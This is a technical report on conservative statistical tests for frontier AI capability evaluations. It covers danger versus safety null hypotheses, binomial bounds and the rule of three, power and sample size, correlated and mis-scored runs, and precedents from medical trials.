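# Conservative statistical tests for monitoring AI capabilities under noise and model error

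## What capability monitoring measures and how its verdicts can be wrong

Capability monitoring is the repeated testing of an AI system to judge whether it has become capable enough that it could contribute to serious harm. Developers of the most advanced general-purpose models run these tests during training and before release, mostly on skills relevant to biological and chemical weapons, cyberattacks and the automation of AI research. The scores, pass or fail results, task times and resource use are recorded in a performance log, which evaluators use to estimate the system's capability over time. They then compare the estimate with a capability threshold, the level at which a developer or regulator requires stronger safeguards.

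OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) sets two thresholds for each of three areas. A model at the "High" level significantly increases existing risks of severe harm, which OpenAI defines as the death or grave injury of thousands of people or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. The company promises not to release such a model until safeguards have sufficiently reduced the risk. A model at the "Critical" level creates a new kind of threat, and safeguards must be in place during its development as well.

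These thresholds are verbal descriptions. For instance, a model reaches the High level in biology when it gives a novice with basic technical training meaningful help towards making a known biological or chemical threat. No automated test measures that directly, so OpenAI attaches "indicative thresholds" to its tests. These are scores, chosen beforehand, that suggest a model may have reached the level. Anthropic, a rival developer, writes in its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) that it cannot yet specify in much detail which evaluations will determine whether a model has passed a threshold, and it calls for strong arguments for safety instead. A statistical test can show at most whether a model's score lies below some number. More data from the same test will not show whether that number is the right threshold.

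### What goes into the log

The simplest log is a count of passes and failures on dangerous tasks, or on harmless stand-ins for them. An evaluator might have a model attack a mock network forty times and record how often it gets in. Many such tasks test skills that experts believe attackers need to cause severe harm but now lack. *Frontier Capability Assessments*, a report from the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, calls these skills bottlenecks. A low pass rate is evidence that the bottleneck remains. The strength of that evidence depends on how well the experts chose the bottleneck, since a model that fails at devising new threats may still help an attacker in a way that nobody tested.

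Pass rates depend on how hard the chosen tasks are, so they are difficult to compare across tests. Time horizons address this by measuring a task's difficulty by how long it takes a person. Evaluators time skilled people on a range of tasks, run the model on the same tasks, and fit a curve of the model's success rate against the human times. The horizon is the task length at which the curve crosses a stated success rate, often 50 per cent. According to *Substantive Frontier Model Evaluation for Beginners*, a primer from the Washington think tank CSIS, the UK government's AI Security Institute reported in May 2026 that the length of cyber tasks leading models can complete on their own had been doubling every few months. At that pace, a horizon measured for one release may be badly out of date by the next.

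A combined capability index squeezes many benchmarks into one number. Jafari, Ozcinar and Anbarjafari (2025), in *A Mathematical Framework for AI Singularity*, define one as

I = b − Σ wᵢ log(Lᵢ / Fᵢ),

where Lᵢ is the model's loss (a measure of its error) on benchmark i, Fᵢ is the lowest loss that anyone could reach on it, the weights wᵢ add up to one and b fixes the zero point. The drawback is the averaging. With ten equally weighted benchmarks, a tenfold fall in the loss ratio on a single dangerous skill raises the index by 0.23, which is no more than a 21 per cent fall on all ten would do (own arithmetic).

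None of these logs measures what a person can do with a model's help. In *Evaluating Human-AI Safety*, Vaccaro, Song and colleagues (2026) propose to measure this human uplift by comparing the performance of people who have only ordinary tools such as web search, people who also have the model, and the model working alone. Their uplift ratio divides assisted performance by unaided performance. If the unaided group scores zero, the ratio is infinite, and they treat this as a flag for a new capability that needs the closest scrutiny. In a small study, this can happen by chance. If unaided people succeed 5 per cent of the time, a control group of 20 will have no successes in 36 per cent of studies (own arithmetic, assuming independent participants). Results also depend on the task. CSIS describes one study in which non-experts using a leading model had 4.7 times the odds of writing a feasible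 protocol for recovering a virus, and a 153-person laboratory trial of mid-2025 models that found no significant effect on completing the multi-stage work.

Research speed is the hardest of these quantities to log. Anthropic counts its threshold for automated AI research as met if its models could replace its entire research staff at competitive cost, or if AI progress runs at double its earlier rate and automation is a plausible main cause. Doubling means two years' progress in one, so if effective computing power had been growing ninefold a year, it would have to grow 81-fold. OpenAI sets one of its Critical levels at achieving a generation's improvement in a fifth of the time it took in 2024, sustained for several months. Anthropic's comparison requires earlier periods of at least three model generations, and a log of model generations has very few entries.

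### From raw runs to a verdict

Suppose a developer has set an indicative threshold at a 20 per cent success rate on a simulated cyberattack. Evaluators run the model 40 times, and it passes four times. This report calculated the figures that follow from the binomial distribution, assuming that the runs are independent, have the same probability of success and were scored correctly.

The estimated success rate is 4/40, or 10 per cent, half the threshold. But a model with a true success rate of 20 per cent would score four or fewer passes in 7.6 per cent of such batches. A one-sided confidence bound quantifies this uncertainty. It is a limit, computed from the data, that lies on the stated side of the true value with at least a chosen probability. Here the 95 per cent upper bound is 21.4 per cent, the success rate at which four or fewer passes would have only a 5 per cent chance. Since this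 is above the threshold, the log does not support a certificate.

Statisticians reach the same answer by testing a null hypothesis, a statement that they keep unless the data count strongly enough against it. Here the null is that the success rate is 20 per cent or more. This is a danger null; a safety null would be that the rate is below 20 per cent. The significance level is the highest allowed probability of rejecting the null when it is true. The evaluators chose 5 per cent, and because the probability of 7.6 per cent is above that level, they cannot reject the null. The verdict is undecided because they cannot raise an alarm either. The 95 per cent lower bound on the success rate is 3.5 per cent, so the log is also compatible with a rate far below the threshold.

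| | 40 runs | 80 runs |
|---|---|---|
| Certificate | 0–3 passes | 0–9 passes |
| Undecided | 4–12 passes | 10–22 passes |
| Alarm | 13 or more passes | 23 or more passes |
| Chance of a certificate if the true rate is 20% | 2.8% | 2.9% |
| Chance of a certificate if the true rate is 10% | 42% | 72% |

The last row gives the test's power, which is the probability that it rejects its null hypothesis when a stated alternative is true. Here the alternative is a true rate of 10 per cent. If the evaluators had planned 80 runs from the start and seen eight passes, the estimate would again have been 10 per cent, but the upper bound would have been 17.3 per cent and they would have certified the model. Doubling the runs reduces the number of undecided verdicts on models whose true rate is below the threshold. It hardly changes the chance of wrongly certifying a model exactly at the threshold, because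 the significance level already limits that chance.

A log with no passes needs the same treatment. If a model gives harmful output on 1 per cent of prompts, a test of n prompts will find no harmful output with probability 0.99ⁿ. Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, calculates that it takes 299 prompts to bring this chance of false certification below 5 per cent. AdvBench, a public benchmark of 520 prompts, is large enough for that, but far too small for a harm that occurs once in a thousand prompts, which it would miss 59 per cent of the time (own arithmetic).

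All of this deals only with sampling error. Kaur adds two conditions that more runs cannot guarantee. The test inputs must represent what the model will encounter in use, and a good result must reflect a general property of the model rather than familiarity with the test. OpenAI regards any single round of testing as a lower bound on capability, because users keep finding better prompts and tools after the evaluation ends. A model's capability can therefore exceed an upper bound on its measured success rate.

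### False certificates, false alarms and undecided logs

A false certificate is a verdict that capability is below the threshold when it is at or above it, and a false alarm is the reverse. A false certificate mostly harms people outside the developer, above all the victims of an attack that the model made easier, who had no say in the test. A false alarm delays the developer, increases its security spending, reduces its revenue and keeps a useful tool from its customers. In cybersecurity, a false alarm can also reduce safety, because defenders use the same models to find and repair vulnerabilities. CSIS warns against over-restricting the models for that reason.

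The Frontier Model Forum holds that missing a harmful capability has more serious consequences than running extra tests, and Vaccaro and colleagues also consider a missed danger the worse error. They recommend that studies have at least 95 per cent power, at a 5 per cent significance level, to detect the smallest uplift that would be a safety concern. When the null hypothesis is "no uplift", such a study has at most a 5 per cent chance of missing an uplift that large and a 5 per cent chance of a false alarm if there is no uplift. This standard is far stricter than that of the under-powered studies they criticise, but it sets the same limit on both errors rather than a tighter one on missed dangers.

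The developer often runs the test itself, and a false alarm affects it immediately, whereas much of the harm from a false certificate falls later and on others. The developer therefore has an incentive to interpret ambiguous logs in its own favour. One defence is to fix the rules before the data arrive. *Refuse, Decompose, Refresh* (2026), a protocol for AI evaluation, freezes its safety criterion in advance and does not accept disappointing statistical power as a reason to change the safety denominator later. It labels each structural hypothesis "PASS, FAIL, or NOT ESTIMABLE".

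The third label, undecided, is the right verdict when the data support neither a certificate nor an alarm. An evaluator who has only two verdicts must file such a log under one of them, and can then easily treat "we found no danger" as "safe". OpenAI's internal Safety Advisory Group has three options: it can find that a threshold has been crossed, find that it has not, or ask for deeper research. On 7 August 2026, OpenAI wrote in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it "cannot rule out" Critical capabilities in Astra, a model it had not yet released. Without waiting for a settled verdict, OpenAI tightened security and paused internal work that fell short of the new controls. Eleven days later, its *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) still described the evidence as preliminary.

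### Robust, conservative and fail-safe

A method is robust if its output changes little when some of the data are bad or an assumption is somewhat wrong. The remaining error may be in either direction. Suppose several graders score each of a model's answers, and an evaluator takes the median grade for each answer, averages the medians and compares the average with the threshold. One careless grader hardly changes the average. But the comparison ignores sampling error, so a model whose true capability is just above the threshold will score below it nearly half the time. And if the grading software breaks down and records zeros for most of the graders, the medians will be zero and the evaluator will certify a dangerous model.

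A conservative method favours the less harmful mistake, which here is wrongly withholding a certificate. The upper bound in the 40-run example is conservative as long as its assumptions hold, but it is not robust. If a scorer had marked one of the four passes as a fail, the bound would have dropped from 21.4 to 18.3 per cent, and the verdict would have changed from undecided to a certificate.

That bound is also not fail-safe. A fail-safe method ends in the cautious action when the data, the model or the test itself breaks down. If the test environment crashes at random in 60 per cent of runs and the logging software records each crash as a fail, a model with a true success rate of 25 per cent appears to succeed in only 10 per cent of runs. The 80-run test then issues a false certificate 72 per cent of the time (own arithmetic), although its nominal limit is 5 per cent. *Clean Sheets and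 Checkpoints* (2026), a paper on certificates for AI agents that attempt multi-step tasks, similarly warns that such certificates hold only under assumptions that audits do not test.

A railway signal is fail-safe if it turns red when its power fails. An evaluator can make a monitoring procedure fail-safe in a similar way by issuing no certificate unless every run has a complete transcript and a model known to be capable scores as expected on the same equipment. That rule would have caught the crashes. But if the evaluator then compared the estimate with the threshold without a margin for error, the procedure would still not be conservative. It would also not be robust to a log that was complete but mis-scored.

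The November 2025 paper by Jafari and colleagues conflates the three properties. It offers tests for self-accelerating growth in AI capability that, according to its highlights, tolerate measurement error, data revisions and misspecification (a mismatch between the statistical model and the process that produced the data). The highlights also say that the tests "are intentionally conservative so they fail safe under ambiguity". But being conservative does not make a test fail safe, as the crashing test environment shows. The paper's section on robustness is a short summary that omits the theorems and proofs "for brevity". Its decision rule certifies safety when a test fails to find danger and a check on physical limits succeeds.

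For the claim to be true, a test would have to return an undecided verdict or an alarm whenever the log is ambiguous, whether because there are too few runs, the scores are unreliable or the curve was wrongly chosen. It would also have to keep the chance of a false certificate under a stated limit in each of these cases. Too few runs is the easiest case, and whether a test can handle even that depends on its choice of null hypothesis.

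## Which hypothesis must be rejected before a model is called safe

Evaluators with only a short log usually cannot reject the null hypothesis, whichever one they chose. If the null is that the model is dangerous, they withhold the certificate. If the null is that the model is safe, they can easily mistake their failure to find danger for a finding of safety. A developer that runs no tests has no data against either null, so it can never earn a certificate under the first, but it always passes under the second if "danger not shown" counts as safe.

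Let p be a model's true success rate on a dangerous task, and p₀ the rate that represents the capability threshold. The danger null is that p is at least p₀, and the safety null is that p is below it. In *When Can We Conclude a Dangerous Capability is Absent?*, a paper for the machine-learning conference ICML, Bukkapatnam and Karuturi build their method on the danger null and ask when k successes in n independent trials allow evaluators to conclude that p is below p₀. In their view, evaluators readily show that a model can do something, but rarely show rigorously that it cannot do it at the rates that matter for policy.

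### The exact test of the danger null

If the trials are independent and have the same success rate, the number of successes X follows the binomial distribution:

P(X ≤ k) = Σ C(n, i) pⁱ (1 − p)ⁿ⁻ⁱ, summed from i = 0 to k,

where C(n, i) is the number of ways to choose i trials out of n. Few successes count against the danger null, so evaluators certify the model if X is no larger than some cut-off c. They want c to be as large as possible while the chance of a false certificate stays at or below the significance level α.

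The danger null covers every success rate p from p₀ to 1. A model with a higher success rate is less likely to score c or fewer successes, so the chance of a false certificate is greatest when p equals p₀. Evaluators therefore need to check only that P(X ≤ c) at p₀ is no more than α. The exact upper confidence bound leads to the same decision, as it did for the 40-run log. *Available Guardrails* (2026), a paper on certifying the error rates of machine-learning systems, explains this equivalence and uses it to plan how much data a certificate requires.

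A cleverer test would not need less data. *Certified by Abstention* (2026), a paper on programs that check an AI system's reasoning, cites a classical theorem that among tests that add no randomness to the decision, none with the same false-certificate rate at p₀ has more power. Two other kinds of confidence bound did no better in any of the paper's 21 settings.

When the model never succeeds, the test becomes the one behind Kaur's figure of 299 prompts, with a general p₀ in place of 1 per cent. Evaluators may certify after n clean trials if

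(1 − p₀)ⁿ ≤ α, or equivalently n ≥ ln α / ln(1 − p₀).

At a significance level of 5 per cent, this takes 59 clean trials for a p₀ of 5 per cent, 299 for 1 per cent and 2,995 for 0.1 per cent. (These figures and the other binomial results in this section are own arithmetic, assuming independent, correctly scored trials with a constant success rate. Correlated runs or a grader who misses successes would make false certificates more common.)

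By a shortcut known as the rule of three, the required number of clean trials for 95 per cent confidence is about 3/p₀, and after n clean trials the upper bound on the success rate is about 3/n. The rule works because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3 and, for small p₀, the logarithm of 1 − p₀ is close to −p₀. Kaur credits the formal version to a 1983 paper by Hanley and Lippman-Hand. The approximation is slightly conservative, giving 60 trials for p₀ = 0.05 and 300 for p₀ = 0.01, where the exact answers are 59 and 299. For 99 per cent confidence, the 3 becomes 4.6.

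### When a failed search for danger counts as safety

Suppose evaluators use the safety null with p₀ at 5 per cent and have time for only ten trials. They raise an alarm if the model succeeds more often than a 5 per cent success rate could plausibly explain. At that rate, the model would succeed two or more times in 8.6 per cent of ten-trial runs, which is too often for a test at the 5 per cent significance level. It would succeed three or more times in 1.2 per cent of runs, so they set the alarm at three successes.

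A model with a true success rate of 20 per cent, four times the threshold, has two or fewer successes in 68 per cent of such tests. If evaluators call a model safe whenever the test raises no alarm, they will pass this one about two times in three. The test keeps false alarms to 5 per cent but doesn't control how often an unsafe model is called safe.

If the null hypothesis is that the model is dangerous, the same ten trials can never certify it as safe, and evaluators can work this out before running them. A model with a success rate of exactly 5 per cent has a 60 per cent chance of failing all ten trials, and the upper confidence bound on the success rate after ten failures is 25.9 per cent.

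The table gives a model's chance of passing under each rule when p₀ is 5 per cent. With 59 trials, seven or more successes trigger the safety-null alarm.

| True success rate | Danger null, 10 trials | "No alarm" under the safety null, 10 trials | Danger null, 59 trials | "No alarm" under the safety null, 59 trials |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0% | over 99.9% | 55% | over 99.9% |
| 5% | 0% | 98.8% | 4.8% | 97.3% |
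| 10% | 0% | 93% | 0.2% | 62% |
| 20% | 0% | 68% | under 0.1% | 3.5% |

Running more trials only partly helps when the null hypothesis is that the model is safe. With 59 trials, evaluators catch nearly every model at 20 per cent, but they still pass a model at twice the threshold more often than not. They set the alarm so that a model exactly at the threshold passes at least 95 per cent of the time, however many trials they run. The decision rule of Jafari and colleagues has the same weakness, because its check on physical limits does not make the test for danger more sensitive.

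Bukkapatnam and Karuturi applied their tests to published evaluation data and report that several widely cited evaluations with negative findings were underpowered at the thresholds that the accompanying policy claims implied. Fifty failures in fifty attempts, for instance, are compatible with a success rate of up to 5.8 per cent, so they cannot support a claim that the model succeeds less than once in a hundred attempts.

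One remedy is to keep the null hypothesis that the model is safe, but to count "no alarm" as evidence of safety only if the test had enough power. *VERITAS* (2026) applies the same power requirement in a system of AI agents that test medical hypotheses on images. The system labels a hypothesis "refuted" only if the result is not significant and the study had at least 80 per cent power to detect the smallest effect of interest. It labels non-significant results with less power "underpowered". In the paper's example, a study of 13 patients had only 38 per cent power, so its non-significant result is essentially no evidence against the hypothesis, although a yes-or-no scoring scheme would count it as a correct rejection.

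Eighty per cent power is too low for a safety certificate, since evaluators would miss a real effect of the stated size one time in five. If they require 95 per cent power at p₀, a model at the threshold goes undetected at most 5 per cent of the time. This is equivalent to the danger-null test, whose null hypothesis is that the model is dangerous. Whichever hypothesis analysts label the null, the test supports a safety claim only if it limits the chance of passing a dangerous model.

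### The price in undecided verdicts

The 59-trial test requires little testing, but it is hard to pass because a single success denies certification even to a model whose true success rate is below the threshold. A model with a true success rate of 1 per cent, a fifth of the threshold, gets through 59 trials without a success only 55 per cent of the time. To have an 80 per cent chance of passing, its success rate would have to be below 0.38 per cent, about a thirteenth of the threshold.

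Evaluators can allow for an occasional lucky success by planning a longer test. To keep false certificates at or below 5 per cent, they need 93 trials if they permit one success and 124 if they permit two.

| True success rate | 59 trials, no successes allowed | 93 trials, one allowed | 124 trials, two allowed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% (the threshold) | 4.8% | 5.0% | 5.0% |
| 2% | 30% | 44% | 55% |
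| 1% | 55% | 76% | 87% |
| 0.1% | 94% | 99.6% | over 99.9% |

With the longer designs, evaluators certify many more of the safer models and issue almost no additional false certificates. Evaluators need 181 trials, with up to four successes allowed, to have at least a 95 per cent chance of certifying a model whose true success rate is 1 per cent.

Evaluators have to choose the design before they see the results. Suppose they run 59 trials, see one success, extend the test to 93, see a second, and extend it again to 124, applying the cut-off from the table at each stage. A model at the threshold then has a 9.3 per cent chance of being certified, almost double the stated limit. Sequential tests avoid this problem by setting their stopping rules in advance. Bukkapatnam and Karuturi derive a sequential version that keeps the guarantees of the fixed test and needs up to 40 per cent fewer trials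 on average when the capability is absent.

Developers usually test several capabilities, and each test adds another chance of a false certificate. Bukkapatnam and Karuturi use standard corrections for this. The simplest, Bonferroni's, divides the significance level by the number of tests. For ten capabilities, each test runs at 0.5 per cent, which limits the chance of any false certificate among the ten to 5 per cent. A clean certificate at a p₀ of 5 per cent then takes 104 trials instead of 59. In *Certified by Abstention*, the checkers accepted so few answers because of a similar correction for trying many cut-offs, not because of the exact test.

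Whether a developer needs the correction depends on how it will use the certificates. If it will release the model only when all ten tests pass, it can leave each test at 5 per cent, because a model that is over the threshold on even one capability will pass that capability's test at most 5 per cent of the time. However, requiring all ten passes can make a model that is below every threshold likely to fail. A model with a true success rate of 1 per cent on all ten tasks would pass ten independent 59-trial tests only 0.3 per cent of the time, and ten independent 124-trial tests 25 per cent of the time. A developer that wants a usable test for many capabilities should expect to run well over a hundred trials on each.

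### Precedents in medicine and environmental monitoring

Medical researchers faced this problem long before AI developers did. Kaur writes that early drug regulators treated a lack of observed side effects in small trials as evidence of safety, and that failures such as thalidomide led to the modern requirement for adequately powered trials.

The same mistake occurs when researchers compare two treatments. *Absence of evidence is not evidence of absence*, a statistics note for medical readers, describes a trial of two treatments for bleeding veins. The researchers calculated that they needed 1,800 patients, but they enrolled 100. With so few patients, the trial had a 5 per cent chance of detecting a clinically worthwhile difference if one existed, which is about how often such a test reports a difference when there is none. The researchers still concluded that the treatments were equally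 effective.

Before a non-inferiority trial starts, the researchers choose a margin, the largest loss of effectiveness they would tolerate in the new treatment. Their null hypothesis is that the new treatment is worse than the old one by at least that margin. They reject it only if the whole confidence interval for the difference lies on the acceptable side of the margin. A small trial gives a wide interval, so a lack of data leaves the new treatment unproven.

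Equivalence testing applies the same idea in both directions. Researchers run two one-sided tests, one against the null that the new treatment is too weak and one against the null that it is too strong, and claim equivalence only if they reject both. With each test at the 5 per cent level, this is the same as checking that a 90 per cent confidence interval lies between the two margins. A capability certificate needs only a one-sided test, with the threshold rate p₀ as the margin, because a model that falls far below the threshold for cyberattacks is not a concern.

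The outcome then depends heavily on the margin, since a wide enough one lets almost any result pass. *CoVeR* (2026), a paper on saving computation in AI systems that search for information, guarded against this by fixing a margin of two percentage points of accuracy before the full run and also reporting results at tighter margins. Its compute-saving method passed every main test at two points. On one dataset, the non-inferiority test at a one-point margin was inconclusive, which the paper attributes to low power, since the margin was smaller than the difference the data could reliably detect. The paper also treats a pooled analysis as secondary evidence because it ran that analysis after the results for the individual datasets were known.

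In environmental monitoring, the choice of null hypothesis determines who has to collect the data. If an inspector starts from the null that a factory has not polluted a river, the factory benefits when fewer samples are taken. Some rules for contaminated land instead start from the null that pollution still exceeds the clean-up standard, so whoever wants the land released must collect enough samples to reject it. The choice affects AI developers in the same way. A developer that wants to release a model does best to test it as little as possible if the null is that the model is safe, but has a reason to run more trials if the null is that it is dangerous.

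### A trial that found no significant uplift

The 153-person laboratory trial that CSIS describes is a good test of how to read a null result. In *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) recruited people with very little laboratory experience and randomly gave 77 access to leading AI models and the internet, and the other 76 access to the internet alone. Over eight weeks, participants worked without guidance on tasks that together imitate the steps for making a virus from its genetic sequence. The main outcome was completing three of these tasks: growing cells, assembling DNA and producing a harmless virus.

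Four people in the AI group (5.2 per cent) completed all three, compared with five in the internet group (6.6 per cent). Hong and colleagues designed a superiority trial, in which the null hypothesis is that the models do not help, and they could not reject that hypothesis.

That result does not rule out uplift. The ratio of the two success rates was 0.79, but its 95 per cent confidence interval ran from 0.24 to 2.62, so the data are compatible with AI access more than doubling the success rate. The researchers call the study underpowered. They had planned for success rates of about 19 and 40 per cent, but the work turned out to be far harder than expected, and they estimate that the trial had 36 per cent power to detect a doubling of the odds of success.

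The researchers later fitted a statistical model to the pooled data from all five tasks. They estimated that AI access multiplies the success rate on a typical task by about 1.4, with a 95 per cent interval from 0.74 to 2.62 and an 85.5 per cent probability that the effect is positive. (The upper end matches that of the earlier interval by coincidence.) Because they chose this analysis after the trial, it is weaker evidence than a planned one. But other results also suggested uplift. The AI group had the higher completion rate at 21 of the 22 steps the researchers tracked.

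METR (2026), an organisation that evaluates AI models, nevertheless calls the trial very informative. It surprised most of the experts and forecasters who had made predictions, and several people lowered their estimates of current risk somewhat. That was reasonable if they had expected a large uplift in percentage points. The predicted success rates were 12 per cent without AI and 27 per cent with it, a rise of 15 points but a ratio of only 2.25. The 95 per cent interval for the observed difference runs from about −10 to +7 points (own arithmetic, using Newcombe's method for two proportions). The data therefore reject the danger null that AI access adds 15 points or more, but not the danger null that it at least doubles the success rate.

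The verdict depends on the margin and on whether it is expressed as a difference or a ratio. Where many people might try and few succeed, the ratio seems the better guide to harm. A rise from one success per thousand attempts to two is a tenth of a percentage point, but it doubles the expected number of successes. If AI access made no difference and 6.6 per cent of each group succeeded, the trial would have needed roughly 365 people per group, nearly five times as many as took part, for an 80 per cent chance of rejecting the null hypothesis that access doubles the success rate at the 5 per cent level (own arithmetic, using a normal approximation for the logarithm of the ratio).

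Hong and colleagues conclude that the models of mid-2025 "did not substantially increase" novices' completion of complex procedures. Their trial supports this if "substantially" means 15 percentage points, but not if it means a factor of two. They do not claim to certify the models, and they warn against using their results as a worst-case estimate.

### The case for the safety null

Using "the model is dangerous" as the null hypothesis has drawbacks, and there are serious arguments for making evaluators prove danger instead. A missing safety certificate can delay a useful product, just as a false alarm can, even though nobody has shown that the product is harmful. Most things people build are not catastrophic, so a rule that presumes danger until someone proves otherwise could block a lot of harmless work.

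Concern about delay is a good reason to adjust the danger-null test, but not to abandon it. A regulator can raise the significance level from 5 to 20 per cent. With a threshold p₀ of 5 per cent, a model then needs only 32 trials without a success to pass, and a model with a true success rate of 1 per cent passes 72 per cent of the time. The regulator accepts up to a one-in-five chance of certifying a model at the threshold. That risk is high, but it is known and others can challenge it. Under the safety null, the chance of passing a dangerous model rises the less the developer tests.

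A missing certificate does not have to count as an alarm, since the verdict can be undecided, as it was for the 40-run log. If evaluators run both tests on a 124-trial log, two or fewer successes give a certificate, 11 or more give an alarm, and 3 to 10 leave the verdict undecided. The null hypothesis that the model is safe is then used only to limit false alarms, the purpose it is suited to.

A harder objection is that it may be impossible to prove that a capability is absent. OpenAI treats any single round of testing as a lower bound on capability. *What AI evaluations for preventing catastrophic risks can and cannot do* (2024) goes further and argues that testing cannot establish an upper bound at all. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025), from Google DeepMind, gives an example of how a test can differ from the threshold it is meant to check. Evaluators cannot observe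 whether an amateur could build a biological weapon with a model's help, but they can check whether the model helps the amateur pass a multiple-choice test on making a pathogen.

The problem is worse when harms are rare. Kaur compares two hypotheses, a given rate of harmful output and half that rate, and asks when a test that finds no harmful output would at least halve the odds in favour of the higher rate. Even a test with 100,000 prompts would not do so if the higher rate were below about 1.4 in 100,000. Kaur concludes that in such cases evaluators should stop asking for larger benchmarks and look for other kinds of evidence.

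Some safety certificates are unattainable, but that does not justify passing models without them. If no feasible test could have found the danger, failing to find it tells evaluators almost nothing, yet evaluators who take safety as the null hypothesis would still pass the model.

Proving absence is also sometimes easier than the objection suggests, because the number of trials needed depends on how often a dangerous model would show the behaviour being tested for. Kaur gives a hypothetical red-teaming campaign, in which skilled people try to draw out harmful behaviour, that succeeds 90 per cent of the time against a dangerous model and 10 per cent of the time against an acceptable one. One failed campaign provides as much evidence as about 4,400 clean prompts on a benchmark where the corresponding rates are 0.1 and 0.05 per cent. Under the danger null, p₀ is 90 per cent and two failed campaigns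 are enough for a certificate, since both would fail against a dangerous model only 1 per cent of the time. The 90 per cent figure needs separate justification, because no number of failed campaigns can establish it.

Tasks with several steps can also make low risk easier to certify. *Clean Sheets and Checkpoints* considers an agent that must pass four milestones in order and has failed all ten attempts at each. If every failure sends the agent back to the beginning, those forty failures are enough to certify, at 97.5 per cent confidence, that it has at most a 1 per cent chance of completing the whole task within 169 attempts. If it keeps its progress after a failure, the limit falls to 10 attempts. Both figures assume that the agent does no better at any milestone in real use than in the test. The paper's definition of a valid evaluator uses a danger null, because it limits the chance of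 certifying an agent whose risk is too high and otherwise allows the answer "unresolved".

The dispute over upper bounds is partly about what the bound is meant to cover. Redwood Research's *When does capability elicitation bound risk?* defines a capability evaluation as one that produces an upper bound on the model's score on some measure of risk in a particular deployment. By that definition, a test that can only detect danger is not a capability evaluation. *Safety Cases* (2024) accepts that developers can argue for safety from a model's inability to do harm, but treats the argument as conservative only if they show a large margin of safety, because later additions to a model may make it more capable.

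Developers sometimes act on the danger null without formally testing it, as OpenAI did when it tightened its controls on Astra. Epoch AI, a research institute, reviewed the tests that AI companies use for biological risk and did not find strong evidence that language models can enable amateurs to develop biological weapons. Under a safety null, that would have been a reason to keep existing precautions unchanged. Epoch AI instead concluded that Anthropic was "largely justified" in activating its AI Safety Level 3 precautions, because the danger remained plausible after the tests.

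## Noisy, dependent and wrongly scored results

The 59-trial test limits false certificates to 5 per cent only if the trials are independent and the grader recognises every success. Few real performance logs meet both conditions. Evaluators run the same task several times, build tasks from shared templates, leave the grading to a second model and cut off runs that take too long. Some of these habits lead mainly to false certificates, some to false alarms, and some to both. (Where the text names no source, the calculations in this section are own arithmetic, with exact binomial bounds at 95 per cent confidence.)

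### Repeated attempts at the same task

Suppose evaluators run a model eight times on each of 20 hacking tasks and it never succeeds. If they treat the 160 runs as independent, the upper bound on its success rate is 1.9 per cent. But a model that fails a task once will probably fail it again, so the later attempts add less information than the first.

The design effect, a standard quantity in survey sampling, measures this loss. Let σ² be the variance of a single result, m the number of attempts per task and r the correlation between two attempts at the same task. The average result on a task then has the variance

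(σ² / m) × [1 + (m − 1)r],

because each attempt varies on its own and also shares a covariance of rσ² with each of the m − 1 others. The bracket is the design effect, and the number of runs divided by it is the effective sample size. With eight attempts and r = 0.5, the design effect is 4.5. The 160 runs are worth about 36 independent ones, and the upper bound rises to about 8 per cent. If r were 1, the repeats would add nothing. Only the 20 tasks would count, and the bound would be 14 per cent.

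A correlation of 0.5 is realistic. Mustahsan, Lim and colleagues (2025), in *Stochasticity in Agentic Evaluations*, ran AI agents up to 64 times on each question of two benchmarks. They measured correlations between 0.30 and 0.77 on GAIA, which tests multi-step reasoning and tool use, and between 0.50 and 0.71 on FRAMES, which tests gathering facts from several documents. The lowest value came from an older model, GPT-4o, on the hardest GAIA questions, of which it solved 6.6 per cent. This case most resembles a log with few successes, but it rests on one model and 26 questions.

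Evaluators cannot estimate r from the hacking log because all 160 entries are the same, which leaves no variation to divide between tasks and attempts. They must take r from other logs or fall back on the 14 per cent bound. That bound holds for any r as long as the tasks are independent of one another, because a model is never more likely to fail all eight attempts at a task than to fail a single attempt. The 8 per cent figure is an approximation, since the design effect describes the variance of an average, not the chance of a clean log. It is conservative here, as even the least favourable spread of success rates across tasks with a correlation of 0.5 gives a bound of 7.5 per cent.

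Ignoring the correlation can greatly increase error rates. With a threshold of 5 per cent and 160 independent runs, evaluators may certify a model that succeeds in at most three runs, and a model exactly at the threshold is certified 3.9 per cent of the time. If its success rate varies between tasks (following a beta distribution) so that r is 0.5, it is certified 26 per cent of the time. False alarms also become more common, because correlated results spread further in both directions. *Transport-Safe Evaluation of LLM Agents* (Ameur, Bouzefrane and Banerjee, 2026) simulated eight equally good systems on 400 tasks from 40 code repositories. An analysis that treated the tasks as independent found a false difference in 18.8 per cent of simulations, compared with 3.5 per cent for one that accounted for the repositories.

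The remedy at the planning stage is to divide a fixed number of runs among more tasks, with fewer repeats of each. Mustahsan and colleagues compare two ways of dividing 400 runs when results vary five times as much between tasks as within them. Running 100 tasks four times each gives a standard error 68 per cent lower than running 10 tasks 40 times each.

### Tasks that share a source

In the hacking example, 160 different tasks with one attempt each would have justified the bound of 1.9 per cent, provided the tasks were unrelated. Many benchmarks contain related tasks, such as several questions about the same text or variations on the same template.

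In *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, Miller (2024) used clustered standard errors, a method from the social sciences, to account for dependence between questions. The method adds a term to the usual variance for every pair of questions in the same group, so the interval widens when results within a group tend to rise and fall together. On DROP, a reading test with 9,622 questions about 588 passages, the clustered standard error was 3.05 times the ordinary one, so the test was only about as precise as one with a thousand independent questions. On another reading test, RACE-H, the ratio was 1.10.

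Qiu (2026), in *How Many Sources, Not Just How Many Problems*, measured the harm from dependent results on GSM-Symbolic, a set of school mathematics problems made by varying the details of templates. When a small model answered 100 problems from 100 templates, its score had a standard deviation of 2.7 points across draws of problems. When the 100 problems came from only 10 templates, the standard deviation was 9.2 points. Intervals that assumed independence stayed about as wide, so the share containing the true score fell from 99 to 51 per cent. Programming tasks from the same repository were much less alike, with a median correlation of 0.034, against about 0.74 for problems from the same template.

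Qiu also tried estimating the correlation from other data, widening each interval by the square root of a design effect estimated on 15 separate questions. These intervals contained the true score 93 to 98 per cent of the time. A common alternative, resampling whole groups from the test itself, failed when there were few groups. When all 40 programming tasks came from one repository, its intervals never contained the true score. Qiu's method did worse when a problem counted as solved if any of 16 attempts succeeded, which matters because an attacker can usually try more than once. Under that rule, its coverage in the most concentrated test was only 76 per cent.

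### Small samples and noisy runs

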